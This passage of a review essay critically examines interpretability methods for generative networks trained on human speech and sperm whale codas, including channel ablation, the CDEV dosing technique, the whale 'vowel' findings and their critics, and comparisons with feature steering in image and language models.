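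Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš conclude that columns do not correspond one-to-one to speech sounds, and that a vowel's column also holds information about the sound next to it. They filled three adjacent places with copies of a vowel column from *suit*, a vowel column from *greasy*, or a mix of the two. All eight possible arrangements produced outputs that began with an [s] and sounded roughly like *see* or *sue*.

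That explanation fits *suit* and *greasy*, where an [s] comes right before the vowel. But the paper reports the repetition test only for columns from these two words. If a vowel column from a word without [s] also produced a hiss when repeated, the hiss would more likely come from how the convolutional layers handle repeated columns.

To find where the [s] was stored, Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš divided the 1,024 channels into 16 groups of 64, then kept one group at a time and set the others to zero. With three copies of a *greasy* column as the input, channels 257 to 320 gave only a vowel, a group starting at channel 641 gave only a hiss, and channels 577 to 640 gave both. So some groups of channels are enough to produce the [s] or the vowel alone.

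The test doesn't show that any of these groups is necessary. To show that, the researchers would have had to remove one group and keep the other 15. They suspect that the channels hold a lot of redundant information, in which case the remaining groups might well make up for the missing one.

### Does the network need 1,024 channels?

If the channels are redundant, a generator might work with far fewer. Ferenc Šegedin tested this in a June 2025 paper, *A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs*, by training ciwGANs with either 8 or 1,024 channels in the fully connected layer. The 8-channel networks still produced recognizable speech, even though that layer had less than 1 percent of the usual number of weights.

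The main experiment used two training sets to study a rule that [s] never comes right before a vowel. One set contained six words that follow the rule, such as *scope* and *gasp*. The other kept three of these words and added *bossy*, *sap* and *six*, which break it. Each word had 300 computer-generated recordings. After training, Ferenc Šegedin bypassed the fully connected layer and fed random numbers directly into the convolutional layers.

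The random numbers produced almost nothing like speech with 1,024 channels, but with 8 they produced varied sequences of speech-like sounds that followed none of the training words. Ferenc Šegedin measured the gap between the end of each [s] and the start of the next vowel in the 8-channel networks. In ordinary outputs, the gap was about 21 milliseconds longer when the training words had kept [s] and vowels apart. Bypassing the fully connected layer made no statistically significant difference to this effect. The paper concludes that the convolutional layers can learn a rule about neighboring sounds independently of the words that contain them.

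The design makes this plausible, because a convolutional layer applies the same filters at every point in time, while the fully connected layer has separate weights for each position. The paper's stronger claim, that the rule affects the outputs equally with and without the fully connected layer, goes beyond the data. The estimated effect was about a third smaller without the layer, and the uncertainty ranged from almost no effect to a slightly bigger one. Each training set also had only one 8-channel network, so something other than the rule could explain the difference between the networks.

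Fewer channels do not always make a network easier to interpret. Šegedin, in *Evaluating Wasserstein GAN Discriminators as Models of Well-Formedness judgments*, later narrowed the discriminator's last layer instead. The training words had two vowels, which were always the same in one condition and always different in the other. With 1,024 channels, the discriminator trained on matching vowels scored new words with matching vowels 3.04 points higher on average. With 2 channels, the difference was 0.66 points and no longer statistically significant. Šegedin had hoped narrowing the layer would produce single units that detect whether the vowels match, but found none at any width.

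## Do the methods work on unknown data and on other kinds of network?

Beguš knew what to listen for in the speech experiments, but nobody knows which properties of sperm whale sounds matter to the whales. Biologists classify the whales' codas by the number of clicks and their rhythm. A 1+1+3 coda has two widely spaced clicks and then three quick ones, and a 9R coda has nine at regular intervals. Beguš and colleagues developed causal disentanglement with extreme values (CDEV) to look for other properties that might matter. They posted a preprint in 2023 and published the journal version in August 2026.

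### A dosing experiment on a generator

They trained a fiwGAN on 2,209 codas from sperm whales living off Dominica. The codas belong to the five most common of about 22 types in the local dialect, and each of these five types has at most five clicks. The network's latent code consists of five variables, called bits.

Beguš and colleagues raise one bit at a time from −1 to 12.5 in 22 steps and keep the other four bits at 0. They reuse the same 2,500 settings of the random variables at every step, so they can compare the sounds from each setting when only the bit's value changes. This produces more than a quarter of a million sounds, so software has to measure them.

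Let Yᵢ(t) be a measurement, such as the number of clicks, for the i-th setting when the bit equals t. The average treatment effect is the average change from a baseline dose t₀:

$$\hat{\tau}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[Y_i(t) - Y_i(t_0)\right]$$

N is 2,500. The baseline is either −1 or 1, and neither is as natural a choice as "no drug". Outputs at −1 are often just noise, and during training the bits only ever took the values 0 and 1. The incremental causal effect avoids choosing a baseline. It is the change per unit of dose from one step to the next, averaged over all settings and all steps:

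$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta Y_i(t)}{\Delta t}$$

N_t is the number of steps. Beguš and colleagues count the agreement between the two estimators as support for their results, but it adds little. When the steps are equal, everything between the first and last dose cancels out of the sum, leaving the average treatment effect from one end of the range to the other, divided by the length of the range.

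As a further check, the researchers fitted decision trees that predict each measurement from all 100 inputs, then calculated how much each input contributed to the predictions. The inputs that contributed most were mostly the same bits. But the trees were fitted to the same generated sounds, so this check can't detect a problem with the sounds themselves.

### What each bit changed

Several bits affected the number of clicks within the training range, but beyond it the effect of bit 1 kept growing while the others leveled off. Beguš and colleagues therefore conclude that bit 1 encodes the number of clicks. By the same reasoning, they match bit 0 to the average frequency of the clicks and bit 3 to spectral regularity, meaning how little that frequency varies from click to click within a coda.

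The journal article shows these results as graphs, but the preprint gives numbers. The table lists the incremental effects for doses of 1 and above, per unit of dose:

| Bit | Number of clicks | Mean frequency (Hz) | Variation in frequency between clicks (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.082 | 128.6 | −10.4 |
| 1 | 0.079 | 11.0 | −10.4 |
| 2 | −0.087 | 4.6 | −30.7 |
| 3 | −0.038 | −8.7 | 21.1 |
| 4 | −0.083 | −15.2 | −21.8 |

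The result for mean frequency is the clearest. Bit 0 has more than eight times the effect of any other bit, raising the frequency by about 1,500 Hz between doses of 1 and 12.5. Over the same range, bit 1 adds about 0.9 clicks, but bits 0, 2 and 4 each remove about as many, so bit 1 stands out only for the direction of its effect. Similarly, bit 2 changes the variation in frequency more than bit 3 does, but in the opposite direction.

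Beguš and colleagues interpret the leveling off as disentanglement, in which each bit's main effect dominates and its side effects fade. A simpler explanation is that, past a certain point, a larger value mostly makes the same sound louder, so the curves should flatten whatever the bit encodes.

According to the preprint, bit 0's effect on mean frequency differs from that of the other bits only at a dose of about 5. An effect that appears only at extreme values may play no part in ordinary outputs, as was the case with z41 and z98 in the first speech experiment. The journal article relies on earlier work on speech for its claim that values in the training range already produce the effects. Measuring mean frequency with bit 0 at its two training values, 0 and 1, would test this more directly.

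Beguš and colleagues also trained a second model from scratch, with six bits. One bit again stood out for its effect on the number of clicks (bit 0 this time, since roles change between training runs), and another again had a smaller one. This replication covers the number of clicks, which biologists already considered important, but not the two new acoustic properties.

### Codas the network never heard

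Raising bit 1 also brought the clicks closer together and made their spacing more even, whether the output had 2 clicks or 11. Real codas with more clicks tend to be more regular and more tightly spaced too. Some outputs resembled the 9R type, which was not in the training set. Beguš and colleagues take this as evidence that the network inferred a property of whale codas that was absent from its training data.

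Two details weaken that conclusion. When the click detector described in the preprint could pick out clicks in several valid ways, it selected the most evenly spaced set. Outputs get noisier as a bit rises, so the detector could have contributed to the regularity, although the journal article reports that the conclusions don't depend on the detector's specific settings. The training clips also contained faint clicks from other whales, so the network may sometimes have been trained on clips with more than five clicks.

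### From the model to the whales

The experiment shows that raising bit 0 raises the average frequency of the generated clicks. Beguš and colleagues state that their causal claims apply to the model, not to whales.

Beguš and his colleagues infer that frequency is important to the model. They argue that the generator has only five bits, so it should use them for properties that make codas convincing. But training rewards the generator for encoding any property that the Q-network can recover from the sound, including one that reflects the whale's depth or identity. CDEV also can't find a property that nobody thought to measure. Bits 2 and 4 have no match so far, and they could encode something outside the list of candidates. Software must also be able to measure each candidate in noisy audio, which is why the doses stop at 12.5.

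The idea that whales use frequency to communicate is a separate hypothesis. The preprint's abstract said the method suggests that sperm whales encode information in these properties, but the journal's abstract says only that they are important to the model for generating believable and informative data.

### Do sperm whales have vowels?

Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) followed up the clue about frequency in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, which examined 1,375 codas from whales wearing recording tags. They removed the gaps between clicks to make patterns in frequency easier to see. Some codas, which they call a-codas, had one formant below 10,000 Hz, at about 5,780 Hz on average. Others, which they call i-codas, had two, at about 3,757 and 6,579 Hz. The names are a loose analogy with human vowels. They also found codas whose formants rise or fall from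 click to click, which they call diphthongs.

In 78 percent of the codas, every click was of the same kind, and in another 12 percent only one click differed. A random side effect should produce more mixing of clicks within a coda. Depth is a more serious concern, because it correlated with the frequency of the spectral peaks at 0.59. The team replies that both kinds of coda occur at many depths, and that a falling and a rising diphthong occurred one after the other in a single dive. In one session, a tag on a neighboring whale also recorded nearly the same spectra as the caller's own tag.

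The paper presents this as a case where AI interpretability predicted an unknown fact that acoustic analysis later confirmed. That is partly fair, because CDEV pointed to frequency, which most earlier work on codas had ignored. But people found the two categories, and the recordings came from the same tagging project as the network's training data, so they are not an independent sample of whales.

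Several marine biologists are unconvinced. In Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, Luke Rendell of the University of St. Andrews calls the comparison to vowels "completely nonsense", because there is no evidence that whales respond to the difference. He also says that each click consists of several pulses, which can create ripples in a recording that look like the reported pattern. Beguš answered that his team had found the same pattern in other laboratories' recordings but had not yet published that work. Stephanie King of the University of Bristol suspects that the pattern reflects how alert or relaxed a whale is, which Shane Gero, a co-author of the paper, considers possible. Denise Herzing of Florida Atlantic University objects to the word "vowel" but finds the pattern "well worth exploring".

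The forum post *How articulate are the whales* reanalyzes the published data. In more than half of the combinations of peak-detection settings tried, at least 90 percent of the peak counts stayed the same, although the author had expected the categories to depend on those settings. The author still attributes i-codas to interference between sound that leaves the whale's head directly and sound that first reflects off an air sac, partly because a click is too short for muscles to shape. Commenters pointed out that the whale could adjust its anatomy between clicks, which answers the argument about speed but doesn't rule out interference.

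Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026) then studied how whales use the two kinds in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*. Kemeny (2026) summarizes the results in *We're one step closer to understanding the sperm whale 'alphabet'*. Codas of the 1+1+3 type were split evenly between a and i, while other types were more often a. When a whale switched from one kind to the other, the first click of the new coda sometimes still matched the old kind. These patterns are hard to explain as random recording faults, but they are compatible with King's suggestion. In the Scientific American article *Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language*, Mason Youngblood, a whale communication researcher outside the project, said the sounds can undeniably convey more information than previously thought, and Beguš said nobody knows for certain whether they carry meaning.

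Researchers have already used the categories to study ship noise. Smithsonian Magazine's *Sperm whales seem to change their calls when ships are near* describes a comparison of more than 1,000 codas from 13 whales. When ships were near, the researchers detected more a-codas and found a-codas and i-codas harder to tell apart, according to National Geographic's *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls*. The whales may be changing their calls, but noise could also hide one of the two peaks that define an i-coda.

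### Turning features up in images and text

Researchers had intervened on image generators before Beguš began his speech experiments. David Bau and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, used a second network to label objects in generated pictures, then looked for internal units that were active wherever a given object, such as a tree, appeared. Switching off the tree units in a generator of church scenes removed trees from the pictures, and switching on door units could add a door to a wall but usually not to the sky. Like Beguš and colleagues, they measured an average causal effect over many random inputs. But they intervened inside the network and at chosen places in the picture, as Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš later did with channels of the fully connected layer. Changing a latent variable, by contrast, can affect the whole sound at once.

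Language models present a different problem, because a single internal unit usually responds to many unrelated things. One solution is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) extracted up to 34 million features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

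This is close to setting z11 to −15, since in both cases researchers fix one quantity far beyond its usual values and infer its role from an exaggerated output. But Beguš can test all 100 latent variables one by one, while nobody can inspect millions of features by hand. Speech researchers can also check for an [s] with a spectrogram, whereas checking a feature for deception or bias depends on a disputed concept, and often on another language model's judgment of the text. Whale codas are much harder to check than speech because, although Beguš can count clicks reliably enough, he has no established list of units to compare them with.

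### Does a strong push reveal the normal mechanism?

Both approaches face the objection that strong interventions put a network into states it never normally reaches. In language models, such interventions can substantially worsen the output. In *AxBench*, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of steering two models toward a given concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the steering methods. Stronger steering brought out the concept more, but the answers followed the user's instructions less well. This trade-off is a practical matter when controlling a model, but it also affects interpretation, because the clearest demonstrations may come from a network that is no longer working normally.

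Even a moderate intervention can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that changing activity along a chosen direction can alter a language model's answer through a pathway dormant on ordinary inputs. Other researchers dispute how often this makes an interpretation wrong. The same worry about misleading interventions led Beguš to discard z41 and z98.

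Distributed alignment search, a popular method, learns which direction in a model's activity has a desired effect when changed. *Perturbation* (Rozner and Shain, 2026) discusses earlier findings that this method can produce substantial effects even in models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Rozner and Shain instead train a model briefly on one altered example and observe which other examples are affected. In one trained model, their method separated the *-er* of *teacher* from that of *taller* with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. With random weights, the score was 0.52.

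CDEV is less prone to this error because it doesn't search for a direction. But the article doesn't describe a comparison with an untrained generator, where a bit set to 12.5 would also dominate the input and could shift the average frequency in a consistent direction. Running the same bit values through untrained generators would show how large an effect to expect without any learning, and would require no new recordings.

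### Have others taken up the methods?

Beguš and Zhou proposed extending their approach to speech transformers such as wav2vec 2.0, a model that learns from recordings by filling in hidden stretches. Nobody appears to have published such a study. The extreme-value technique doesn't transfer directly, because wav2vec 2.0 takes real audio as input and has no random latent variables to set to extreme values. A researcher would have to manipulate internal units instead, which amounts to steering.

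Averaging a layer's activity is easier to transfer to other kinds of network, but would show less. The transformer layers of wav2vec 2.0 produce 50 values per second for each unit, so their average could directly represent vibrations only up to 25 Hz, far below the pitch of a voice. The model's earlier convolutional layers produce more values per second and would be a better place to apply the method.

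Research on newer speech models mostly uses tools from work on text. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) studies language models trained on a mix of speech and text. It takes the final step, which turns activity into words, and applies it to the intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens. In one model, the word being spoken was among the top ten candidates in at least one layer 62 percent of the time, although the model was not trained to transcribe speech. Beguš and Zhou's method similarly reads an inner layer in the format of the output, but that output is sound rather than text.

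Few researchers other than Beguš and his co-authors seem to have used his methods. Chen and Elsner used his regression and interventions to study nasal vowels, and Barman and colleagues adapted his architecture to Assamese. No one outside Beguš's circle of co-authors appears to have used CDEV yet. *WhAM* (2025), a later coda generator from Project CETI, cites the whale study as an example of GANs that can produce coda-like audio.

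Baas and Kamper (2023), in *Disentanglement in a GAN for Unconditional Speech Synthesis*, built a more modern speech GAN with a latent space designed to be disentangled. Simple additions and subtractions in that space can, for example, change the speaker's voice while keeping the word. They cite Beguš as well as Chen and Elsner, note that most of these studies rely on older GANs, and hope that better ones will help. Their generator would be well suited to testing whether extreme latent values still isolate single sounds when the speech is of higher quality.
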